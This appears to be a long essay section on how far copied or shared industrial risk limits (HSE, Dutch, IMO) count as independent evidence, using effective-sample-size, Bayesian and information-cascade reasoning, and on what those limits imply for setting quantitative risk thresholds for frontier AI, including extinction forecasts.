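Limits on individual risk usually look uniform and FN lines scattered, partly because the two sets come from different organisations. Lewis took his individual limits from general practice in the oil industry, which follows HSE, and his FN lines mostly from regulators. Governments disagree about both. Their upper limits on individual risk to the public differ by a factor of 100, and so do the four FN lines above at 10 deaths.

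Lewis also compared a small sample of international oil companies and found that their FN lines varied about as widely as the regulators' did, although he thought the industry broadly agreed on individual risk. These companies face similar hazards and hire the same consultants, so differences in the benefits of their work can hardly explain this contrast.

Copying explains it well. A company setting individual limits needs only one number for workers and one for the public, but an FN line needs a height, a slope and a starting number of deaths. With five possible heights, two slopes and two starting points, two companies choosing at random would pick the same line 5% of the time, compared with 20% for a single number with five possible values. Companies also had less to copy for FN lines. HSE extended its individual limits from nuclear power to all risks at work in 2001, but when Lewis wrote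 in 2007, its only general figure for societal risk was a single point, at 50 deaths.

An FN line also needs a rule about how much activity it covers. The Dutch line for transporting dangerous goods applies to each kilometre of route, and it allows 100 metres of road as much risk as an entire chemical plant. Spouge and Skjong point out that a single line for all ships would be too strict for large ships and too lenient for small ones, and might lead owners to replace one large ship with several small ones that together kill more people. An individual limit avoids this problem because it applies to the risk to one person, however large the plant or ship.

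Shared accident statistics would produce some of the same contrast. Industrial countries count deaths at work and on the roads every year, but one of them may go for decades without an industrial accident that kills 100 people, so regulators have no ordinary rate to start from. The difficulty with this explanation is that industries which do calculate from their own records seldom end up with HSE's numbers. Aircraft designers started from about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems, and divided that equally among about 100 possible failures:

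1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour for each failure.

European air traffic managers used past accidents and expected traffic growth to arrive at a figure of 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours. That figure does not look like a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. The statistics therefore give moderate support to a common limit for workers, which several countries could have taken from the death rates of their most dangerous trades, and little support to a common limit for the public.

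The governments that chose limits for themselves did not agree about personal danger to the public. This counts against the idea that independent judgment produced the contrast because people everywhere agree about personal danger and disagree only about disasters. The companies and international bodies that do agree mostly have HSE as a common source, which strongly favours borrowing in their case. The IMO, for example, took its individual limits from HSE. It had no suitable number to adopt for its FN lines, so it did its own work, using what Spouge and Skjong describe as a consistent method for taking account of the value of shipping to society.

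From 1981, guidelines from the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate set a target of 1 in 10,000 a year for the chance that any one kind of accident would disable an oil platform's escape routes, shelter or main structure. The directorate withdrew them in 1990 to encourage operators to develop their own criteria. In 2015 Spouge and Skjong reported that the approach was still in wide use. Some operators in Norway and Britain had kept the regulators' old criteria, others had taken theirs from industries on land, and some had developed their own. In 1995 the Norwegian company Statoil limited the risk to its employees to 10 deaths per 100 million hours, which is about 1 in 4,000 a year at 2,500 hours and four times stricter than HSE's limit. Most operators have since stopped publishing their criteria, so outsiders can no longer tell how many chose their own.

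## How much evidence related criteria provide

Seven bodies or industries set the maximum risk to a member of the public at 1 in 10,000 a year. They are HSE, London Underground, the British government in its airports policy, the consultancy DNV, the IMO, the oil companies whose practice Lewis described, and the ICRP, which Spouge and Skjong list at that level. Five governments set the maximum for housing near hazardous plants at 1 in a million: the Netherlands, Flanders, Denmark, Western Australia and New South Wales.

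Several of the bodies took their risk limit from another, so the twelve limits are not twelve separate judgments. A copied limit can still be evidence, because the body that copied it might have rejected it. Statisticians and philosophers have studied how much evidence a set of partly copied opinions provides, and their methods give a rough answer for risk limits.

### Three claims the agreement might support

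People may cite regulators' agreement on a risk limit as evidence that the limit is workable, that societies really hold the judgment behind it, or that the judgment is morally right. The agreement supports these three claims to different degrees.

Copying barely weakens the claim that a limit is workable. The trouble Hong Kong and the Netherlands had enforcing their limits helps another government estimate what a limit will cost, wherever the number came from. But a limit as lenient as HSE's is workable simply because few firms come near it.

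Copying greatly weakens regulators' agreement as evidence that societies hold the judgment, because a government that copies another's limit has not asked its own people.

Agreement on a limit is evidence that the limit is morally right only if the people who agree are good at judging which risks it is fair to impose. Engineers and officials wrote most of the limits, and few of them lived beside the plants. A moral argument also does not get better when more people repeat it. HSE protects the public more than workers because workers know the risk and have some choice, and that reason would be no stronger if other regulators gave it too.

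The calculations below therefore use a specific version of the second claim, that people in industrial countries generally think nobody should have to bear a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year from a plant.

### The effective number of sources

Suppose twelve analysts each estimate how often a certain kind of valve fails. If their errors are unrelated, averaging the estimates cancels part of the error, and the average is much more accurate than a typical single estimate. If all twelve used the same faulty database, their estimates are wrong in the same direction, and averaging does not remove the shared error.

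Statisticians measure this with the correlation r between the errors, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If every pair of sources has the same correlation, n sources are worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. This is the effective number of sources. Twelve criteria with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.3) = 2.8 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.8 they are worth 1.2.

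| Correlation | 12 sources are worth | 100 sources are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100 | No ceiling |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The last column is 1 divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, lengthening the list from 12 bodies to 100 would add the equivalent of half an independent source. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) also found, for estimates whose errors follow a bell curve, that the value of each further source can fall very quickly and that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones.

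Researchers have recently measured such correlations in panels of AI judges, which are language models that grade answers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, a panel of 21 judges had an average correlation of 0.36 and was worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), five judges were worth 1.96 independent ones, and another four added only 0.22. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agree.

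Those researchers could measure the correlation because they knew the right answers and could see when two judges made the same mistake. Nobody knows the right answer for tolerable risk, so the correlation between two regulators can only be guessed from their documents. The gap between families of models still suggests where to look for further evidence. Another British firm with HSE's limits is like another judge from the same family, so it provides less evidence than a government with its own regulatory tradition.

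The formula also leaves out something important, which is whether the bodies agree more readily on good numbers or on bad ones. Suppose each of two bodies adopts a number with a probability of 75% if it suits local judgment and 25% if it does not. If they decide separately, their agreement is 9 times as likely for a suitable number as for an unsuitable one. Now suppose they always decide alike about suitable numbers, because both recognise the same good evidence, but decide separately about unsuitable ones. The ratio is then

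0.75 / (0.25 × 0.25) = 12.

If they instead decide alike about unsuitable numbers, because both fall for the same mistake, it is

(0.75 × 0.75) / 0.25 = 2.25.

If suitable and unsuitable numbers are equally common, the correlation between the two bodies is the same in both cases, yet their agreement provides about five times as much evidence in one as in the other. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, made this point against an attempted proof that agreement is always more reliable when the experts are more independent. The proof assumed that dependent and independent groups are equally likely to agree on a truth, so any extra agreement in the dependent group must be on falsehoods. If the groups are instead equally likely to agree on a falsehood, the extra agreement is on truths and the result reverses.

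Wright also thinks independence is valuable because people with different skills and knowledge can catch more errors. Ten identical experts who decide separately are, in effect, checking the same evidence ten times. This fairly describes much of the work on risk limits, including the shared figures for rock climbing. Residents, trade unionists and lawyers might have raised objections that another risk engineer would not.

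### From sources to odds

Bayes' rule gives the degree of confidence that a number of sources supports. The odds on a claim after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that a body working alone is three times as likely to choose 1 in 10,000 if people generally hold that judgment as it is if they don't. One such body choosing that limit turns even odds into 3 to 1, two turn them into 9 to 1, and twelve turn them into 531,441 to 1 (3^12). Counting twelve bodies as independent when only two are therefore overstates the evidence by a factor of 59,049.

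As a rough shortcut, the effective number of independent criteria can replace the actual count. Twelve criteria worth 2.8 independent ones give odds of about 21 to 1, and twelve worth 1.2 give odds of about 4 to 1.

Even odds are a generous starting point. If the right number were equally likely to be any of the five powers of ten from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, the odds on 1 in 10,000 would start at 1 to 4. One independent body choosing 1 in 10,000 would then raise the probability that it is right to 43%, two would raise it to 69%, and twelve would make it almost certain.

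### Borrowers that could have refused

A government that borrows a number may still have looked at it first. Suppose it would take HSE's limit with a probability of 0.9 if the limit suited local judgment and 0.6 if it did not. Its adoption then multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. That is half the multiplier of an independent judgment, but ten governments that screen the number separately give

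1.5 × 1.5 × ... (ten times) = about 58 to 1,

which is as much as three or four independent bodies would give. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.85, each adoption multiplies the odds by only 1.06, and ten give 1.8 to 1. Ten such borrowers are worth about half of one independent body.

A table of limits would look the same whether or not the bodies that borrowed them did so carefully. Careful borrowers refuse a number that does not suit them 40% of the time, while the others refuse one 15% of the time. For risk limits, we therefore need to know how often a body considered a foreign number and rejected it.

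At least three governments used their own judgment in setting risk limits. New South Wales kept its own limits instead of HSE's, Western Australia declined to set a number for accidents with many deaths, and Hong Kong's slope engineers left out the British lower limit. There is no similar record for the organisations that adopted HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000.

Rejections are evidence too. With the careful borrowers' probabilities, a government rejects a suitable number 10% of the time and an unsuitable one 40% of the time, so each rejection divides the odds that the number is suitable by four. Three rejections divide them by 64, which cancels all ten adoptions. But a ministry that considers HSE's limit and decides against having one seldom publishes that decision. If a table lists ten adopters and omits three such ministries, its reader will infer odds of 58 to 1 when the full evidence is about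 evenly balanced.

The figure of 58 to 1 also assumes that the ten governments screened the number separately. If they all hired the same consultancy, one consultant's view may have decided the outcome for all of them. With a correlation of 0.3 between their decisions, ten screenings provide as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones, and the odds fall to about 3 to 1.

### Information cascades

Copying can make agreement worthless as evidence even when every regulator acts sensibly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes informational cascades, in which people who have seen what others did before them do best to follow, regardless of their own information.

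In a simple model, regulators decide one after another whether to adopt a limit. Each has private evidence, such as a local survey, that favors the correct decision three times out of four. Each can see what earlier regulators decided but not why. Before seeing any evidence, they consider adopting and rejecting the limit equally likely to be correct, and they toss a coin when the evidence is balanced.

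1. The first regulator follows its own survey. If it adopts the limit, everyone can infer that its survey was favourable, which is worth 3 to 1.
2. The second regulator also adopts if its survey is favourable. If the survey is unfavourable, the two surveys cancel out and it tosses a coin. Its adoption is therefore weaker evidence, worth 1.4 to 1.
3. The third regulator sees two adoptions, worth 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 to 1 together. An unfavourable survey of its own would divide this by 3, leaving 1.4 to 1 in favour. So it adopts whatever its survey found.

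Every later regulator is in the same position as the third. Ten adoptions in a row therefore favor the limit being suitable by 4.2 to 1, the same as two adoptions, whereas ten independent adoptions would favor it by 59,049 to 1. If the limit is unsuitable, there is still a 16% chance that the first two regulators adopt it and all the others follow.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of later theory, concluded that cascades make poor use of what people know, produce inaccurate decisions and leave mass behaviour fragile. A little new evidence can reverse the behaviour because the followers are all relying on the choices of the first two people.

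HSE's limits on individual risk have not changed in more than thirty years, which may count against a cascade, since cascades are fragile when new evidence arrives. However, limits that few activities approach produce very little new evidence. The model also assumes that regulators cannot see each other's reasons, but HSE published its reasons, so a follower could have read how little reasoning lay behind the limit for the public and discounted it. The model better fits an engineer who sees the three numbers in an oil company's manual, a ship rule and a consultant's table, and sets aside her own doubts about whether 1 in 10,000 is strict enough.

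### Whether an agreeing follower counts

Philosophers have debated the same problem about experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asked how a layperson should treat a claim that many experts share. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However many followers there are, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own belief.

Goldman showed this with Bayes' rule. Call the claim H, and suppose that expert X believes it and then expert Y does too. The two beliefs together multiply the odds on H by

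Suppose regulators X and Y both believe H, the claim that a particular risk limit is sound. The strength of the evidence that their beliefs provide for H is [P(X believes H if H is true) / P(X believes H if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X if H is false)], where the second ratio assumes that X believes H. If Y would copy X whether or not H is true, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence.

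If Y is a blind follower, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1 and the bracket has no effect. The same is true if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the percentage is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The borrower with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.85 is very nearly a non-discriminating reflector, although it looks independent because it sometimes says no.

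Y can add evidence in two ways. Y may reach H by a separate route, as when two scientists run different experiments. Or Y may start from X's reasons, look for objections that X missed, and find that those reasons still hold. For risk limits, ICI's calculation from its own accident record is a separate route, although it led to a different number. Western Australia's two consultations are closer to the search for objections.

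Goldman also considered what to assume when nobody knows how an expert reached a view. He rejected the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion to treat experts as independent until there is evidence to the contrary, because people in one field very often learn from the same third person. Risk specialists plainly do, so a government's limit should not by default count as a full, separate judgment when its source is unknown.

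Coady replied in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle is not true in general. Alves and Posselt explain his reason in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate. Somebody who repeats a weather forecast without understanding it may still be a good judge of meteorologists. If several sensible people trust the same forecaster because they know her record, their trust is evidence that her forecast is good.

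On this view, the governments and companies that followed HSE are vouching for it. That counts for something, because HSE had a good reputation for engineering and inspection. But people can't check a risk limit the way they can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather every day. HSE's followers could tell that it was a competent regulator, but not whether it was good at judging the most risk a neighbour should bear.

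Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and rejected the principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing. She argued that agreement does count when it comes from someone who relies on a source but has checked its reliability and watches for contrary evidence. Someone who merely repeats the source is no longer its equal as a judge of the question. She therefore thought no general rule about dependence was necessary.

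Barnett (2019) answered her in *Belief Dependence* with an example about telling the sex of a chicken. Millions of rational people, who may never have met, use the same rule, based on how the bird struts, and the rule is right 90% of the time. If nobody can misapply it, a million of them calling a chicken male is no stronger evidence than one, because anyone who knew the rule could have predicted that they would agree. On Barnett's test, extra opinions add nothing when the agreement was certain in advance, and they usually add more the less certain it was.

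Barnett also gives the example of a student who is right five times out of six. If a second, equally good student independently gets the same answer, the chance that it is correct rises from 83% to 96%. If the second student copies blindly, the chance stays at 83%. If he copies but has a 50% chance of noticing and correcting a mistake, and never changes a right answer to a wrong one, their agreement raises the chance that the answer is correct to 91%.

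By this test, London Underground's agreement with HSE adds no evidence, because it has to use HSE's numbers and anyone could have predicted that it would agree. The same is true of a consultant who surveys existing limits and recommends the most common one. Barnett describes a student who asks three friends and adopts the majority's answer. The student's view adds nothing for anyone who already knows what the friends think. Two regulators who each rounded the death rate of the most dangerous large trades would also have been bound to agree, even if neither had heard of the other. Their agreement would be useful evidence that the statistics were alike, but the choice of method would need separate support.

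### An estimate for the risk limits

These tests give a rough range for how many bodies derived each limit independently. The low figure counts only bodies whose own reasoning led to the number. The high figure adds those that may have reasoned independently but already knew the number or left no record of how they chose it.

| Limit | Bodies that use it | Separate derivations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, workers | HSE, London Underground, DNV, IMO, oil companies | 1 |
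| 1 in 10,000, public | The same five, British airports, ICRP | 1 to 3 |
| 1 in a million, maximum for housing | Netherlands, Flanders, Denmark, Western Australia, New South Wales | 1 to 2 |
| 1 in a million, lower limit | HSE, London Underground, DNV, IMO, oil companies | 1 to 2 |

HSE is the only source that certainly counts as independent evidence for the public limit of 1 in 10,000. The airport study and the ICRP may not be independent of HSE, because the study came after HSE's limit and specialists close to the ICRP also advised HSE. Among the five governments with the stricter limit, the Dutch decision was partly independent and Western Australia's may have been. The other three are too closely connected to these two to count as further evidence.

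The twelve bodies that set a maximum risk for the public represent between two and five separate derivations, which support two different numbers. Derivations of different numbers should not be counted together, because the Dutch choice of 1 in a million does not support 1 in 10,000 and may be evidence against it.

Three sets of assumptions show how far the odds on 1 in 10,000 can move. All start from even odds, and in each a full independent judgment multiplies the odds by 3 if it agrees and divides them by 3 if it disagrees.

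| | Sceptical | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's own reasoning | × 2 | × 3 | × 3 |
| British airport study | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 3 |
| ICRP | × 1 | × 1 | × 3 |
| DNV, IMO and oil companies, each | × 1.06 | × 1.06 | × 1.5 |
| Odds from the bodies that agree | 2.4 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 | 91 to 1 |
| Governments that count against | Three | One | None |
| Final odds | 11 to 1 against | 1.8 to 1 in favour | 91 to 1 in favour |

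Counting all seven bodies as independent would have given 2,187 to 1, which is 24 times higher than even the generous result.

The governments with stricter limits make the most difference. In the sceptical column, the Netherlands, Hong Kong and Western Australia count as three separate refusals to expose people to a risk of 1 in 10,000, which divides the odds by 27. The generous column leaves them out because their limits mainly govern housing and new development, while HSE's must also cover old refineries. Both readings are defensible, but Hong Kong also applies its limit to existing plants, which favours counting at least one government, as the middle column does.

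The next largest difference comes from the ICRP and the airport study, which together multiply the odds by nine in the generous column and leave them unchanged in the sceptical one. Whether the borrowers screened the number matters less, because there are only three of them. Even if each was as careful as the careful governments in the earlier example, together they would multiply the odds by 3.4.

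The middle column is the most plausible of the three. In that column, the probability that people generally hold the judgment is about 64%, or about 31% for somebody who started by treating five powers of ten as equally likely.

The workers' limit rests on only one derivation, but it is a better one. With the same three borrowers, the odds are between 3.6 to 1 and 10 to 1. ICI and Statoil chose stricter limits for their own employees, but those limits are weaker evidence against 1 in 1,000 than a government's refusal would be, because they may only show what a good company can achieve.

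A single document could change these estimates considerably. If DNV's papers showed that its specialists had considered another limit for ship passengers, such as 1 in 3,000, and rejected it for their own reasons, DNV would count as an independent judgment, and the middle estimate for the public's limit would rise from 1.8:1 to about 5:1.

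## What the agreement can support in setting an AI threshold

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that AI companies should state in advance what likelihood and severity of harm would be too much. To show how much thresholds vary between industries and countries, they cite the British nuclear limits on the risk to a member of the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and an American limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour for failures that would bring down an aircraft.

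They describe three ways to choose a limit: look at the risks people already accept, copy other industries, or weigh costs against benefits. They write that most regulators appear to have reviewed and copied existing limits, and suggest this may be why HSE, the IMO and the International Atomic Energy Agency all use 1 in a million (the lower limit, for HSE and the IMO). They do not argue that the limits must be right because regulators agree on them. For AI, they think regulators may need a cost-benefit analysis, because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry.

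Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, use the same British figures differently, to contrast industries that limit the likelihood and severity of harm with AI developers, who mostly set limits on what a model can do. They make no consensus argument either. They credit the figures to Koessler and colleagues, so their paper is not a second reading of the regulator's document. They also leave out that the limits are for a member of the public, so a reader could think 1 in 10,000 is the British limit for workers too.

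Both papers wrongly give the unit as "per plant-year". They cite the 2020 revision of a handbook for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR's limits are on one person's risk of death per year from activities on the site. If each of four reactors on a site could reach a limit of 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, a neighbour could face a risk of 1 in 2,500 a year. Someone who made the same mistake with AI might set a limit for each model, and a company with ten models could then impose ten times the intended risk.

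ONR also attached conditions that neither paper mentions. Its risk framework has no legal status, and inspectors should treat the numbers as approximate guidelines. It warned them against arguing over small corrections to an estimate, since moving a number across a target does not make an unsafe plant safe. In its 2026 consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, ONR keeps both limits but calls the lower one the "regulatory focus level" and tells inspectors not to treat it as a target.

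### What AI developers and regulators use now

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most such policies rely on capability thresholds. For example, a developer decides that a model able to give real help with making a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards, and tests each new model for that ability. Testing for an ability is easier than estimating risk, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that a capability threshold mainly reflects whether a harm is possible and often leaves out how likely it is.

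Developers seldom state how much risk they would accept. In its 2025 policy, since rewritten, Anthropic promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels" and applied this through capability thresholds, according to *all the labs ai safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. xAI's policy specifies a severity of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but gives the probability only as "non-trivial". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore scored xAI 0% on stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers. A developer could call the risk on either the British or the Dutch FN line non-trivial, although the two lines differ by a factor of 1,000 at 100 deaths.

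*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives an example of a limit a developer could set while the severity of harm is still hard to measure, which is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. The figure has no connection with the British limits, and the proposal doesn't tie it to what people accept. The framework also notes that the Federal Aviation Administration, not airlines or manufacturers, sets the limit in aviation, and that no AI developer had stated its tolerance as a probability and a severity.

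*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises AI safety policies for failing to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" and returns to the work of Chauncey Starr, the American engineer whom British and Dutch specialists were citing in the 1970s. If an AI threshold derived from Starr's work resembled the industrial limits, that would be partly because both drew on his work.

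The European Union's AI Act uses computing power as a first filter. It presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The accompanying code of practice requires developers to set criteria for accepting risk and to add a safety margin, according to Ziosi and colleagues. The code's examples of a risk estimate include the words "moderate" and "critical" and a percentage range with letters in place of numbers. A developer can therefore estimate its risks under the code without comparing them with a yearly limit on deaths.

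Experts also disagree about who should choose the number. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate choice, because companies have an interest in a lenient limit. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found general agreement among 166 experts that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

### The case for starting from the British limits

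The best argument for the British limits is that officials defended them in public. HSE said in 1992 that the size of industrial risks had until then tended to be left to experts, some of whom thought public discussion only provoked objections. HSE published its numbers anyway, printed all the comments it received, and revised the document after the Hinkley Point inquiry. A company's internal decision about its own model receives far less scrutiny.

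The limits have also lasted, and ONR proposes to keep them 38 years after HSE first published them. In that time inspectors, operators and consultants have worked out many practical questions, such as whose risk to calculate and what to do about an old plant that exceeds them. A regulator that invented a new number for AI would have to work out such questions again, and companies could accuse it of picking the number to suit its view of them.

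Another argument is fairness. A family has the same interest in staying alive whether the danger comes from a refinery or an AI company, so an AI company that wants a more lenient limit than the refinery's should have to explain why. This argument can justify a minimum standard even if the original number was somewhat arbitrary, just as a new driver has to obey a 70 mph speed limit even if nobody can prove that it should be 70 and not 65.

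But fairness may call for a stricter number than 1 in 10,000. HSE itself used 1 in 100,000 as its benchmark for new nuclear stations. AI developers build new systems every few months, so they are much more like the builder of a new station than the owner of an old refinery.

HSE also said that regulators need not apply exactly the same limits to every industry as to nuclear power, since people accept some hazards more readily than others, but it thought every industry needed clarity about the size of its risks and the limits on them. Fixing a limit in advance also stops a company from looking at its own estimate and then deciding that this much risk is acceptable, as Koessler and colleagues describe. But a fixed limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, so a regulator has to be able to check the calculation.

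### Precedent and evidence

The British limits can serve as a precedent even where one body copied them from another. Courts follow earlier rulings to treat similar cases alike and let people know what to expect, and they don't need each judge to reach the decision independently. London Underground's use of HSE's limits is not evidence that the numbers are right, but it gives railway passengers the same risk limit as people beside chemical plants, and each body that copies the limits extends the precedent.

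When a regulator copies another's limit, it adds almost no evidence of independent judgment. The limit of 1 in 10,000 for risk to the public rests on one to three separate derivations, however many bodies use it.

The difference affects what someone can say in a consultation on AI. They can accurately argue from precedent that shipping, the railways and the chemical industry in Britain already work to this limit. They could cite the same sources as evidence that regulators in many industries have each concluded that this is the most risk people should bear, but that claim is false.

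Anyone who argues from precedent has to adopt the whole rule, including the ALARP duty. ONR points out that even an operator that has reached the lower limit must make further safety improvements if they are reasonably practicable. An AI company that estimated its risk at 1 in 20,000 a year and stopped there would be using the British number but ignoring the ALARP duty.

Anyone who borrows HSE's limit for AI also has to explain why they chose that precedent over others. The Dutch limit is older than HSE's and 100 times stricter. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a LessWrong post that collects safety standards from many fields, reports that American nuclear regulators set a proportional limit, under which a plant may add no more than 0.1% to the risks of accidental death and cancer that people already face. A British regulator writing rules for a British data centre could reasonably prefer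 the British precedent. But Koessler and colleagues note that AI companies offer their services globally and the harm could happen anywhere, so no single country's precedent is the obvious choice.

A precedent also applies only to cases that are similar enough. An AI system differs from a refinery in the number of people it can endanger, which changes what the limits allow.

### When everyone is a neighbour

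HSE's limit protects the person most at risk from a plant. Few people live close enough to a refinery to face anything near 1 in 10,000 a year, and the risk falls quickly with distance. This mostly keeps the total number of deaths low, so the limit does not need to control it.

AI may have no such geography. If a developer exposed each of the world's 8 billion people to a risk exactly at the limit, the expected number of deaths would be

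8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800,000 a year.

An annual risk limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow an expected 800,000 deaths a year if it applied to the world's 8 billion people, and a limit of 1 in a million would allow 8,000. Regulators who set 1 in 10,000 for the neighbours of a plant were not agreeing to 800,000 deaths, because their limits covered far fewer people. Hong Kong's long effort to enforce its own limit, for example, concerned about 83,000.

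A defender of the limit could answer that AI may also save lives, and that the people at risk would share in the benefits, unlike the woman beside the gas plant. If AI-designed medicines saved two million people a year, 800,000 expected deaths might look like a good exchange. Koessler and colleagues agree that benefits should count in choosing the limit. But this is a cost-benefit argument, and the British precedent adds no support to it. Another difficulty is that the people saved would not be the people killed. Shipping's method for weighing benefits uses an industry's revenue, which would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

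HSE's limit also applies to each plant separately. This works because most people live near one hazardous plant or none, but every AI developer could put everyone at risk. If twelve developers each used the full limit, the combined risk to each person would be about 1 in 830 a year, which is above HSE's upper limit for workers. To keep the total at 1 in 10,000, a regulator would have to limit each developer to 1 in 120,000 or divide the total some other way. For space launches, American regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, so the overall level hardly changed.

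Many AI developers now instead measure marginal risk, which is how much their model adds to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that the baseline may be a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. Each company can therefore truthfully report a small addition while the total risk keeps rising. None of the British limits on individual risk is measured against such a baseline, so a marginal estimate of 1 in 100,000 cannot be compared directly with them.

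Measuring risk per year also causes a problem. Suppose one release decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing any given person, and no further risk follows. Averaged over ten years, the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the release seems to comply. ONR has met the same problem with reactors that are temporarily more dangerous, for example during unusual repairs. In its draft, ONR tells inspectors that the operator's justification should not rely solely on numerical estimates or on averaging over a longer period.

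### An event that kills everyone

Any given neighbour of an industrial site would survive most accidents there, but human extinction would kill everyone, so a limit on each person's risk of death also limits the probability of extinction. HSE's upper limit would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, or about 1% over a century. The Dutch limit would allow about 0.01% over a century.

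The individual limits allow smaller disasters to happen more often. If an attack would kill 80 million people, and everyone in the world were equally likely to be among them, each person would have a 1 in 100 chance of dying in it. The attack could then happen once a century without breaking the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. An event that killed a million people could happen in four years out of five. That would be unacceptable, which is why regulators have separate limits on societal risk.

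FN lines do not help much, because regulators drew them for accidents far smaller than a global disaster. The table extends the Hong Kong and Dutch formulas to that scale anyway, to show what limits they would give.

| Deaths in one event | Individual limit of 1 in 10,000 | Individual limit of 1 in a million | Hong Kong FN line, extended | Dutch FN line, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.8 a year | 1 in 125 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
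| 80 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 8 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 6 × 10²² |

The bottom row runs from 10⁻⁴ to about 10⁻²³ a year, a spread of nearly 19 powers of ten. The Hong Kong figure, about 10⁻¹³, means one event in several hundred times the age of the universe. No test could show that a developer met it, so adopting it would in effect ban the technology. Extending a limit line drawn for chlorine stores is not a good argument for a ban, though there may be others that are.

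ONR's draft implies yet another limit on extinction. It sets an upper level of 1 in 100,000 a year for all accidents at a site that would kill 100 people or more. Taken literally, that includes accidents that would kill everyone on Earth, so the limit on extinction would be ten times stricter than the individual limit and 80 million times more lenient than the extended Hong Kong line. The disagreement is already large for accidents of the size these limits were meant for. Koessler and colleagues cite an American survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

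All of these limits count deaths among people now alive. If 8 billion people die in a thousand separate disasters over many centuries, the survivors of each one can rebuild and have children, whereas extinction also prevents every later generation. Anyone who sets a limit on extinction therefore has to decide how much future generations count. HSE did not have to decide this, although it recognised that a decision about risk can move danger from people today to people in the future.

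### Comparing the forecasts with the limits

Several people in the AI industry have put the odds of human extinction from AI far above any of the limits. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance within the next decade at over 10%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A 10% chance over ten years is about 1 in 95 a year, roughly 100 times HSE's upper limit for the public and 10,000 times the Dutch one. Even spread evenly over the next 1,000 years, a 10% chance would only just meet HSE's limit.

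*upper bounds on tolerable risk* makes a broader comparison of this kind. It lists standards for bridges, dams, aircraft, nuclear plants and drug impurities, and argues that many people are too comfortable with odds of extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives. Although the post depends on a long list of standards, it doesn't matter much whether they are independent. If a forecast exceeds the most lenient limit on the list, it exceeds all of them, whoever copied from whom. (The list would be better without the physicists' rule for announcing a discovery, which has nothing to do with how much danger people should bear.)

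The forecasts are the weak part of the comparison. ONR explains that the British limits rest on actual industrial information, so operators should compare them with realistic estimates of risk. Engineers at a gas plant can use records of how often pipes leak. No such record exists for extinction, and the forecasts are opinions that other informed people dispute. Still, Hubinger's 10% would have to be 100 times too high for the risk to fall within the British limit. A company that reported a risk of 1 in 12,000 would have a much weaker case for being within the limit, because the true risk would exceed it if the estimate were slightly too low.

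### What a proposer may claim

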